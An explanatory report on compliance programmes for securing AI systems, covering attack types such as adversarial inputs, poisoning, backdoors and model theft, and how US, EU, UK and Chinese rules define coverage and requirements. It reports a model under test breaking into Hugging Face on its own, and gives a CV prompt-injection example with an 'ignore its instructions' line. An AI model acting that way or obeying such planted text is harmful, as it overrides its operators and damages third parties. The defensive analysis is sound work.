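# AI security compliance programmes: rules for protecting AI systems from attack

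## How AI systems are attacked and what a compliance programme is

An AI security compliance programme is a set of required or recommended practices for protecting AI systems from attack, with a way to check whether organisations follow them and consequences for those that do not. Marcus Comiter proposed the idea under that name in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which he wrote for Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs while he was a doctoral student in computer science at the university.

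An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it malfunction, or to steal or alter its data or model. Accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading a muddy stop sign, are not attacks.

### How training turns data into a model

A stop-sign detector learns to recognise stop signs from examples rather than from written rules. Developers collect a dataset, such as several thousand photographs of road signs, each labelled with the right answer, and run a training algorithm on it. The model is a very large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. For each photograph, the algorithm computes the model's answer, measures how wrong it is (the "loss"), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After enough rounds, the weights encode patterns, such as areas of red or the shapes of the letters, that distinguish stop signs from other signs. The developers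 then stop training and install the model in a car, where it receives new pictures without labels.

Large language models, which produce text, are trained in two steps. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes these as pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous quantity of internet text, and fine-tuning, in which it learns from much smaller sets of good answers and human preferences. Developers also use fine-tuning to try to suppress harmful outputs.

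Training produces a file of weights, which can be copied like any other file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Many companies keep the file in a data centre and let customers reach the model only through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Others put the file on the device that uses it, because a car cannot wait for a distant server to answer and a drone may lose its radio link. An attacker can then obtain the model by buying the car or capturing the drone. Some developers publish their weights. The training data may be stored on the developer's own servers, but much of it came from the public web, and outside contractors may have labelled it.

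### Input attacks, poisoning and theft

In an input attack, the attacker gives a finished system an input crafted to make it err or do what the attacker wants. In Comiter's running example, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign make a self-driving car read it as a green light. Vassilev and colleagues describe a less dramatic published experiment, in which researchers defeated a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. The attack works because the training photographs show signs in sun and shade and from many angles, but cannot show every way a person might tamper with one.

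Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error on a fixed set of pictures. An attacker with a copy of the model can find the right stickers by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the picture to increase the error. This is standard optimisation, and free software does it. Real attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite an investigation of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers went through 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that someone had altered to deceive it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without using optimisation.

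A poisoning attack corrupts the training data or the training process so that the finished model misbehaves. In the Belfer Center report, Comiter imagines a door camera that should admit Alice and turn Bob away. An attacker replaces some of the pictures of Alice in the dataset with pictures of Bob but keeps the labels. After normal training, the system opens the door for Bob. A subtler version installs a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only on inputs that contain a trigger the attacker has chosen, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find it.

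Poisoning is harder to carry out than an input attack because the attacker needs some influence over the training process. Vassilev and colleagues list only a handful of cases from outside the laboratory. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Someone also submitted doctored samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, and the VirusTotal service then misclassified that family. Outsiders could influence all three systems because they kept learning from whatever the public sent them.

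Model theft means copying the weights, or imitating the model by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American developer Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of imitating its model Claude in this way, using over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so individual accounts may not have looked unusual. Training one model on another's outputs ("distillation") is legitimate when a developer does it with its own models, which makes the abuse harder to recognise.

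Theft does damage of its own, but it also makes the other two kinds of attack easier:

- A thief who has the weights can run the optimisation described above in private, for as long as it takes, and try the result on the real system only once it works.
- A thief who has only the training data can train a copy, craft an attack on the copy, and turn it on the original. Such attacks often transfer, because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between one answer and another.
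- For poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues describe a method that starts from a trained model, works out a promising trigger, and retrains the model so that the trigger takes hold. The attacker still has to get the altered file back into use. That takes permission to write to the storage system as well as to read from it, though a break-in may well yield both.

An attacker can fool a model without stealing its weights or data, although theft helps. Someone with only an API account can send variations of an image and observe the model's responses. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. Securing the weights and data therefore makes input attacks harder but does not rule them out.

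### Why there is often nothing to patch

Ordinary software flaws are mostly mistakes, and a programmer who finds one can correct it. In SQL injection, the standard example, a visitor to a website types a database command into a form, and the database runs it. The fix, which is decades old, is to pass the visitor's text to the database through a channel that can carry only data.

Language models have a flaw that resembles SQL injection. Suppose a recruiter's system sends a model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV itself, and the candidate has hidden a line in the document telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. This attack is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the resemblance misleads people. A model has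 no separate channel for data. It receives the instruction and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to give their own instructions priority, which helps, but they cannot create a boundary between instructions and data inside the model.

Image classifiers have a different version of the difficulty. Their faults come from the data and are spread across the weights, so they can't be traced to a particular line of code. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, explains that fixing a weakness may require expensive retraining, and that the retrained model may do worse on ordinary inputs. Sometimes no fix is feasible. If an organisation updates its model continuously or runs many locally adjusted versions, a defence that works on one version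 may fail on another. It is also sometimes unclear what counts as a weakness, since a person who puts on sunglasses may be hiding from a face-recognition camera or shielding their eyes from the sun. NIST announced a theoretical limit on defences in June 2026, a proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt.

Comiter calls attacks on AI "fundamentally different" from traditional cyberattacks. Musser and colleagues do not regard the weaknesses of modern AI models as different in kind from other vulnerabilities, and think existing security frameworks can be extended to cover them. The disagreement bears on whether AI needs its own compliance programme or an addition to an existing one. Part of it can be resolved by separating ordinary security flaws from weaknesses in the model itself. A good deal of theft and poisoning exploits ordinary flaws, such as a weak password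 on the server that holds a model, and these have ordinary fixes. The weaknesses that can't be patched are mostly in how the model responds to hostile inputs. A rule that requires organisations to install security updates within a month can work for ordinary software, but there may be no update that fixes these weaknesses.

### What makes a set of rules a compliance programme

A compliance programme has three parts: requirements, checking and consequences. Encrypting stored weights, for example, is a control, meaning a specific security measure. A programme might require covered organisations to encrypt their weights. An assessor then checks whether the files are encrypted and who holds the keys, or the organisation confirms this itself in a signed declaration. The consequence of failing to comply might be a fine, a lost government contract, or a harsher view from the regulator after a breach.

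Many security documents contain only the requirements. The NIST taxonomy, for example, recommends mitigations but states that its guidance is voluntary and sets no legal standard. Such a document can be very useful to an engineer who already wants to follow it, but it can't compel an unwilling company to comply.

Comiter proposed compliance programmes for AI based on the payment-card industry's security standard, usually known as PCI. Businesses that handle card payments must meet a common list of security requirements and show that they do, or risk penalties. Under his proposal, the regulator of each sector would be in charge.

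### Comiter's two goals and three stages

The compliance programme proposed in the Belfer Center report aims to reduce the number of successful attacks and the damage they cause. The second goal follows from the argument about patching. If some attacks cannot be prevented, a programme devoted only to prevention leaves organisations with no plan for dealing with them. Comiter grouped the required practices into three stages of a system's life.

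- Planning comes before anyone builds the system. The organisation carries out a suitability test, a documented decision on how much AI to use in the task, and reviews how it collects its data and with whom it shares them.
- Implementation covers building and running the system. The organisation protects its datasets, models and system details as carefully as it would protect passwords, and watches both for intrusions and for signs that someone is working out an attack.
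- Mitigation prepares for attacks that succeed. The organisation writes response plans in advance and draws up a shared-vulnerability map, a record of which of its AI systems use the same datasets, models or tools, so that one compromise shows what else is affected.

Mitigation is meant to limit damage. Implementation is mainly meant to prevent successful attacks, but its detection measures also help limit damage, because a response plan cannot be used until someone notices the attack. Planning contributes to both goals. Careful data policies make poisoning and copying harder, and the suitability test can limit damage in advance, because a model that only advises a human official can do less harm when an attack succeeds than one that acts alone.

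A social network's filter for extremist videos illustrates the stages. In planning, the company decides that it needs the filter because no human staff could view every upload, but that people should audit samples of its work. In implementation, it keeps the filter's model and training data confidential and watches for odd behaviour, such as a user submitting the same image a hundred times with small changes. Comiter admits that an attacker doing this is hard to tell apart from a developer testing an app. For mitigation, the company has reviewers ready to take over when the filter fails. Comiter notes that after the 2019 shooting in New Zealand, Facebook's algorithms automatically removed 1.2 million of 1.5 million known uploads of the video, and the company needed other methods for the remaining 300,000.

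The Belfer Center report would make compliance compulsory for government uses of AI and for companies that sell AI systems to the government, with a waiver where an attack would have no effect. Compliance would also be compulsory for high-risk private uses, where a successful attack could seriously harm people, such as self-driving cars and content filters. It would be optional for other uses, so as not to disrupt innovation. Comiter would require organisations to make reasonable efforts, but not to prevent every successful attack. He suggests that regulators go easier on a company that ran an honest suitability test before things went wrong.

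Comiter's proposal gives the least detail on how to check compliance. He mentions audits in passing but does not settle who would carry them out or how often, and he gives no measure of "reasonable" effort that an assessor could apply. Someone designing a programme today can use his list of practices largely unchanged, but needs to find most of the checking methods elsewhere.

### From image classifiers to agents

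Comiter wrote mainly about classifiers, which are systems that label things, such as an image as a stop sign or a video as propaganda. General-purpose models, which write text and code on request, now dominate, along with agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can browse the web, run commands or send email. But as late as March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that predictive systems, which include classifiers, still made up most industrial applications, so a programme has to cover both predictive and general-purpose systems.

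An attack on an agent can do more harm than one that gets a bad email past a spam filter, because the agent acts on what it reads. For example, an assistant with access to a mailbox may be tricked into forwarding its contents to a stranger. David C suggests estimating the damage by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Attacks have also become easier to write, since they can consist of plain sentences on a web page that the agent visits.

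The industry's structure has also changed. One company trains a large model, others adapt it, and still others build products on it, so a weakness in the original can appear in many products under different brand names. Comiter warned about such "monocultures", but his shared-vulnerability map covers only a single organisation. Attackers' aims have widened too. Vassilev and colleagues add a category for general-purpose models called misuse enablement, in which the attacker bypasses a model's restrictions to get help with something harmful. The operator may lose nothing, and the victim may never have used the system. Comiter treated theft mostly as a step towards other attacks, but it now gives the thief a valuable general-purpose product.

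Comiter expected the attackers to be people, anyone from a lone amateur to a hostile state. But according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026), a model that OpenAI was testing acted on its own to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Whether a model's act counts as "deliberate" is a philosophical question, and a compliance programme is better off not depending on the answer, because the break-in affected Hugging Face either way. Rules that require organisations to prepare only for human adversaries would not have covered it.

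## Deciding who has to comply

The designer of a compliance programme has to decide which organisations it covers before choosing any controls. Legislators have mostly drawn the boundary based on who buys the AI system, what people use it for, or how large the model or its developer is. They could also cover everyone who builds or uses AI. Any boundary can leave out an organisation where a successful attack would do serious harm, or burden one where an attack would hardly matter.

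### By buyer

Comiter's rule for government in the Belfer Center report covers agencies and the companies that sell them AI, so whether a company has to comply depends on who its customers are. This is probably the easiest way of deciding who has to comply to put into practice. Agencies already write security terms into contracts, so nobody has to set up a new regulator, and a company that finds the terms too demanding can decline the work. Comiter would let each part of government run its own version. The Department of Justice, for example, could make compliance a condition of its grants to local police forces.

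His waiver covers only uses where "truly no risk of attack exists", and few systems would qualify if reviewers read that literally. Even a program that predicts how many lunches a military base needs will waste some food if someone tampers with it. Reviewers would also have to check what else the system can access, since a lunch forecaster with a login to the base's supply network could give an attacker a way in.

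The US Congress adopted a version of the procurement condition for the military in December 2025, in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon itself to have a department-wide policy on AI security that addresses threats including prompt injection, model tampering, model theft and attacks through suppliers.

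*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the Pentagon acquires, and to change the procurement rules so that suppliers must follow it. A supplier is covered if it has an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host such a system. The system includes its weights, source code and training data, details of how the developers built it, and the software for evaluating it. A firm that only stores a copy of the weights is therefore covered, which makes sense because a thief can copy them from there as well as from the developer.

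Congress also tried to limit the burden. Requirements must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do and, as far as practicable, fit the supplier's own part of the work. The strictest level, for the most capable systems, should give protection similar to that of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and military command. The Secretary must weigh all this against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

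Neither the section 1512 policy nor the section 1513 framework appears to be public yet. The policy was due in mid-June 2026, and a report to Congress was due on 31 August. Section 1513 set a mid-June deadline for a status update but none for the framework itself. In early August, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026) described the report to Congress as still to come.

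Congress wanted the framework to extend existing schemes where feasible, including the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors. But *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that in July the Pentagon suspended the phase that would have brought in outside assessors. A memo that month, the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation 2026-O0025, Revision 2* (2026), told contracting officers to help remove or revise the certification requirements in new and existing contracts. So a supplier can tell from the statute that it is covered, but it seems to have no AI-specific requirements to meet yet.

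The civilian side of government has moved faster. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, has a contract clause for language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not apply when a contractor uses a model only on its own internal systems. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause covers subcontractors only if they handle government data. An executive of the chip maker Nvidia had argued for this limit in a comment to the agency: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

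That principle makes sense for secrets in the data, but it doesn't cover everything an attacker might want. The clause is also limited to language models, so it wouldn't apply if an agency bought a face-recognition camera.

A buyer rule directly covers only the AI that agencies buy. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Congress's auditor. The rule could also protect other customers if vendors secure one product and sell it to everybody. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, makes roughly this case in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, arguing that procurement requirements give vendors a market incentive to build security in. That seems plausible for a general-purpose model, but the rule won't help with a self-driving car or a social network's content filter that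 no agency buys.

### By use

The EU's AI Act draws its main boundary around uses. It applies to providers that put AI on the EU market wherever they are established, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Its heaviest duties, including one on cybersecurity, concern "high-risk" systems. A system can fall into that category by two routes:

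- **Stand-alone uses.** Annex III of the Act lists uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure.
- **AI in regulated products.** Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys and medical devices. AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of such a product, or is the product itself, and the law in question requires an outside body to assess the product.

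The argument for this approach is that harm depends on use. The same image model might sort holiday photographs or look for tumours, and only in the second case could a successful attack kill someone. But somebody has to decide which uses belong on the list, and companies have a reason to argue that theirs do not. Comiter expected this objection from industry. The AI Act lets a provider conclude that its system, although in a listed area, poses no significant risk, perhaps because it does only a narrow procedural task, but the provider must document that assessment and register the system. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but legislators kept a simplified version, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The requirement is worth copying because a regulator can check an exemption only if it knows that someone has claimed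 it.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

The main reason was that the supporting work was late. Companies were waiting for harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and once the EU has cited them in its Official Journal, companies that follow them are presumed to meet the law. Member states were also late in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements needed to enforce the duties. Companies would have had to spend money on compliance before knowing what would count as compliance. The European Commission had warned that such delays could raise costs and slow innovation, and proposed starting the duties once standards or other support tools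 were available. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in December 2027.

The amendment also leaves a large gap for older systems. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can go on selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new duties, unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. As the discussion of patching showed, fixing a weakness in a model may require retraining it. If regulators treat that as a significant change, the fix would make the provider subject to the full set of duties, which gives providers a reason to leave the weakness unfixed.

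The European Union also changed the definition of a safety component because it decided the old one was too broad. The new definition emphasises the provider's intended purpose, and AI that only assists users or improves performance does not count as having a safety function. An attacker has no reason to respect that purpose, but the definition also covers any component whose failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property. This second part is more useful for a security programme because it is based on the consequences of the system going wrong.

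The EU wrote its list to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not specifically to identify the systems that are most dangerous to have attacked, so it differs a good deal from Comiter's choice of content filters and self-driving cars. Content filtering is not on the stand-alone list. The amendment gives the Commission supervisory powers over AI on very large platforms and makes the platforms' existing risk assessments the starting point, but this does not make a content filter a high-risk system. Road vehicles are among the products to which most of the Act does not apply directly, and the EU is supposed to write equivalent requirements into the vehicle laws later. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so this kind of use list cannot replace a defence procurement rule.

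General-purpose models have so many uses that they are hard to classify by use. The EU created separate duties for their providers, which have applied since August 2025, while US states have taken a different approach.

### By size

State laws in the US identify frontier developers by the amount of computation used to train their models. A typical threshold is 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Some duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

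Developers can estimate the computing power before training starts. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights × word fragments in the training data

The six is the sum of about two operations per weight to predict each fragment and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A hypothetical model with 500 billion weights, trained on 40 trillion fragments, would require 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. With 100 billion weights and the same data, the total would be 2.4 × 10^25, well under it.

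The attraction of a size rule is that it's clear and affects few companies. Those companies tend to have the weights most worth stealing and the money to protect them. Nobody has to predict what customers will do with the model. But computing power is only a rough guide to how much damage an attack could do, and it misses several kinds of organisation:

- Operators of small models in dangerous places. A stop-sign detector needs a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations.
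- Developers who imitate a larger model. Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability for far less computing power than the original training took.
- Organisations that hold a model but did not train it. The threshold applies to the developer, while a thief can go after a host or a customer that has a copy.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, so some models fall below the threshold, while cheaper chips bring more companies above it. The revenue test measures whether a company can afford compliance, but it is a poor measure of the harm a theft would cause. A start-up with billions in investment and no sales yet would be exempt, even if its weights were as valuable as any other company's.

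Legislators can combine size with another test, such as whether a company is a Pentagon contractor. A bipartisan Senate bill of October 2026 would create reporting duties and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). This would spare small suppliers, though they can also hold something an enemy wants.

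### Everyone

Applying a rule to everyone avoids arguments about who is covered and leaves no unregulated supplier for attackers to go through. The payment-card standard covers all businesses that take cards, but a card number is worth about the same to a thief wherever it is stolen. AI systems vary much more, from a shop's chatbot to a frontier model, so a requirement that suits one will be too weak or too demanding for the other.

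The EU has tried a mild universal duty. From February 2025 the AI Act required every organisation that provides or deploys AI to ensure that its staff understood AI well enough. The 2026 amendment weakened this, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. Organisations must now take measures to support staff learning but need not guarantee any particular level. If even a training duty was too burdensome, a universal requirement to encrypt and monitor everything would probably not last long. Comiter himself advised against covering all organisations and all uses. He preferred "broad yet shallow" education for the whole field, with closer attention to the uses that could do outsized damage.

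### Five organisations under four rules

The five organisations below, and all their figures, are invented to show how the four rules differ. Suppose that one country could apply any of the rules to them.

- A private hospital uses a bought model that looks for tumours on scans. A successful attack could hide them.
- A frontier developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earns $2 billion a year, all from private customers.
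- A defence supplier with 40 staff sells the army the lunch forecaster described above, with no connection to any other system.
- A social network earns $3 billion a year and relies on a small model to filter extremist videos.
- A university lab trains only small models, but a frontier developer has lent it a copy of unreleased weights for research.

If the test is how much harm an attack could do, a programme should cover all of them except the defence supplier. "Wrong" in the table marks each case where a rule gives a different answer.

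| Organisation | By buyer | By use (EU list) | By size (10^26 and $500 million) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Out, wrong | In | Out, wrong | In |
| Frontier developer | Out, wrong | Out, wrong | In | In |
| Defence supplier | In, wrong | Out | Out | In, wrong |
| Social network | Out, wrong | Out, wrong | Out, wrong | In |
| University lab | Out, wrong | Out, wrong | Out, wrong | In |

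The buyer rule does worst here, although it would cover a public hospital, and would cover the developer if it signed a contract with the Pentagon. Under the EU rule, the main security duty falls on the company that sells the tumour detector, and the hospital has lighter duties as its user. If the vendor first sold the product before August 2028 and hasn't changed the design, the hospital could buy it in 2030 and none of those duties would apply. The EU's high-risk list doesn't cover the frontier developer, although the separate duties for general-purpose models would apply to it. The social network easily meets the revenue test, but its filter is far too small to meet the other test.

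Covering everyone gives the wrong answer for only one of the five organisations, which makes it look better than it is. Most organisations that use AI are probably more like the lunch forecaster's maker than the other four, so in a real economy the same mistake would occur many thousands of times.

Combining the buyer, use and size rules would cover the hospital and the frontier developer but still miss the social network and the lab. Adding content filters to the list of uses, as Comiter wanted, is an easy way to cover the social network. For the lab, a designer can use the wording of section 1513, which covers whoever stores or hosts a system as well as whoever develops it. A size rule with that wording would apply to anyone holding the weights of a model above the threshold, unless the developer had already published them. The lab's duties could then be limited to the machines that hold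 the borrowed weights and the people who can log in to them, and would not extend to its own small models. The defence supplier needs a more generous waiver than Comiter's, for systems where a successful attack would do only minor damage and could not spread.

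## Writing requirements that can be followed and checked

After deciding which organisations a programme covers, its designer has to write the requirements. The designer can set a general duty and leave the method open, list specific controls, or require each organisation to publish and follow its own security plan.

### A duty, a list or a plan

A general duty might require the vendor of a tumour detector to protect it "appropriately" against attack. The same duty can apply to a phone app or a hospital scanner, and it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. But neither the vendor nor the assessor knows in advance how much protection is enough. They may find out only when a regulator disagrees with them, possibly after an attack.

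A list of controls might require the vendor to encrypt the model's weights and have two people approve every change to the training data. An engineer can start work on these the same day, and an assessor can check them without much judgement. But lists go out of date, and they can waste effort on systems that don't need every item. A vendor can also do everything on the list and still have a model that is easy to fool, because some model weaknesses have no reliable fix.

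With a self-written plan, the vendor sets out how it will protect the model and can be penalised if it does something else. Some US state laws on frontier developers work this way. A plan can be as specific as a list while fitting the system as closely as a general duty does, and the assessor only has to compare what the vendor promised with what it did. But the vendor chooses the promises, and its lawyers have a strong incentive to turn "we verify each dataset before training" into "we take steps to verify datasets where appropriate", which is very hard to break. Publishing the plan exposes such wording to criticism, but it also gives vendors a fair reason to leave out details an attacker could use.

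Most real texts are mixtures. The EU, for instance, put a general duty in the law and left the detail to a technical standard.

### The EU's duty and the draft standard behind it

The duty is in Article 15 of the AI Act and applies to high-risk systems. Paragraph 5, as it appears on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. "Where appropriate", they must also deal with five problems specific to AI:

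- data poisoning, which is manipulation of the training dataset
- model poisoning, which is manipulation of ready-made components that the developer trains further
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting training data or copying the model through its answers
- model flaws, which the article does not define.

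Providers need measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these problems. So the EU, like Comiter, expects some attacks to succeed and wants providers to limit the damage.

Article 15 sets firmer requirements for accuracy than for security. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy and robustness. The article does not require providers to declare how their system performed under attack.

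Article 15 also treats errors and faults (paragraph 4) separately from attacks (paragraph 5), though researchers often study them together. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that unwanted changes in a model's output can have adversarial or non-adversarial causes. A smudged scan therefore comes under paragraph 4 and a doctored scan under paragraph 5, even if the vendor uses much the same test for both.

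*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes what a standard would have to add. A document that contains only recommendations cannot give companies the legal presumption that they comply. Too many abstract or open-ended requirements would also be counterproductive. For cybersecurity, the Centre accepts that nobody can prescribe measures in advance for every AI system, and proposes that standards set security objectives and specify how to verify them by testing. The objectives should mostly concern the whole system, because defences inside a model or dataset may not work perfectly. That seems right, because a vendor may be unable to stop every altered scan from fooling its model, but it can show that a doctor still reviews the scans the model clears.

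The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have tried to write such a standard. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) is a draft of about 55 pages, and its main clauses take a provider through the following steps:

1. Describe the system's circumstances, including where it will operate and which assets need protection.
2. Identify its AI-specific vulnerabilities and the threats that could exploit them.
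3. Decide which risks matter and which to accept.
4. Choose measures against each of the five problems in Article 15. Each has separate subclauses on preventing, detecting, responding, resolving and controlling. ("Control" here means limiting the consequences of an attack, which is narrower than its usual meaning in security standards.)
5. Test the system, including its resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality attacks, and test combinations of attacks.
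6. Document all of this.

The draft's stated aim is to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. Assessors need such criteria because Article 15 doesn't define "appropriate". But the subclause on acceptance criteria for tests shares a single page with two other kinds of test and the start of the documentation rules, so it can hardly contain pass thresholds for everything from exam-marking software to medical devices. Providers will probably have to set many of these thresholds themselves.

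If a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers can also use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. In this respect, the standard works partly like a self-written plan. This is sensible while defences are immature, but assessors then have to judge whether the justification is sound as well as check facts.

The draft standard prEN 18282 leaves ordinary cybersecurity, such as protecting the servers, networks and passwords around a model, to other standards. It has no normative references, so it doesn't require users to apply any of those standards. A provider could therefore follow the draft carefully and still leave the easiest route open to attackers. A compliance programme that uses the draft should also name a conventional security standard.

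The draft is not yet a standard. CEN and CENELEC submitted it for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and the German standards body DIN (2026) took comments until 15 July. The catalogue entry gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. Publication alone has no legal effect under the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews a published standard against the law and, if satisfied, has it cited in the Official Journal.

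That process can take only about three months. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert records its citation on 14 October. If prEN 18282 were published in January and cited as quickly, companies would have a little over seven months to apply it before the first high-risk duties start in December 2027.

CEN and CENELEC gained some of this speed through an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the final formal vote if it does well in the enquiry (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, companies could be following a text with known faults that won't be fixed until the second edition. Outsiders also find the process hard to follow, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness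 (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Reading the draft also costs money, from €149.80 at DIN.

Others have written their own checks in the meantime. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the legal article into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness tests. An assessor can answer that in minutes, but a "yes" shows only that a report exists, not that the system did well in those tests.

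Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 into guiding questions. They studied recruitment software built on another company's language model. The software's provider is responsible for compliance but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. If the assessor asks whether anyone poisoned the model's original training data, the provider may not know. Better wording can't solve this unless the rule also obliges the developer to supply the evidence.

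### The UK's code and its named roles

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. It is voluntary and much more concrete than Article 15. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal and include keeping an inventory of assets, securing the supply chain and monitoring the system's behaviour. Each principle has short provisions, most of which name who has to act.

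The code assigns most of the work to three roles. Developers create or adapt the model or system, system operators put it into use, and data custodians control the data and who may use it. One organisation can have several roles. With the tumour detector, the vendor would be the developer, while the hospital would be the system operator and probably the custodian of its patients' scans. An assessor can therefore put each question to the organisation that ought to know the answer. Article 15 describes what the system must be like, but readers have to look elsewhere in the Act to see who is responsible.

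The provisions use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Under the code, system operators "shall" log what the system and its users do, but only "should" analyse the logs for signs of trouble. An operator could therefore meet every logging requirement without anyone looking at the logs. The drafters may have had a good reason, since a small firm can switch on logging much more easily than it can hire an analyst. Still, anyone who copies the code into a compulsory programme should review each recommendation and decide whether to make it a requirement.

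ETSI, a European standards body, used the code as the basis for a technical specification and then for a European standard, EN 304 223. A European standard counts as a harmonised standard only if a standards body adopted it at the Commission's request to support EU law, and the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, for the AI Act standards. A company that follows EN 304 223 may be well protected, but following it doesn't by itself give the company a presumption of compliance with Article 15.

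### NIST's catalogue of controls

NIST already has a long list of controls for ordinary information systems, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53. US federal agencies have to choose controls from it. Many contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to do a check or which files to include.

An overlay is a ready-made selection of controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue for one kind of technology, with the blanks filled in and extra guidance where needed. NIST announced its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* in an August 2025 concept paper and planned overlays for five situations: using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. The approach follows from the view of Musser and colleagues that organisations can extend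 existing security frameworks to AI. An agency that already has staff, software and auditors for SP 800-53 can use them for the overlays too.

The *Cyber AI Profile*, which NIST published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is less specific. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and identifies which outcomes deserve priority. It covers protecting AI systems, which is the subject of an AI security compliance programme, but also using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. A manager could use the profile to decide what to work on first, then use an overlay to tell engineers what to do.

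Neither document carries penalties of its own. They become binding when an agency adopts them or writes them into a contract. A contract that cites either document should give the version's date, because NIST revises its drafts and the supplier needs to know which text an assessor will use.

### China's recommended standards

China's recommended national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It grew out of a 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which has some of the most precise rules in the field. One rule requires the provider to have people check at least 4,000 randomly selected items from its training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. Separate national standards cover training data and data labelling.

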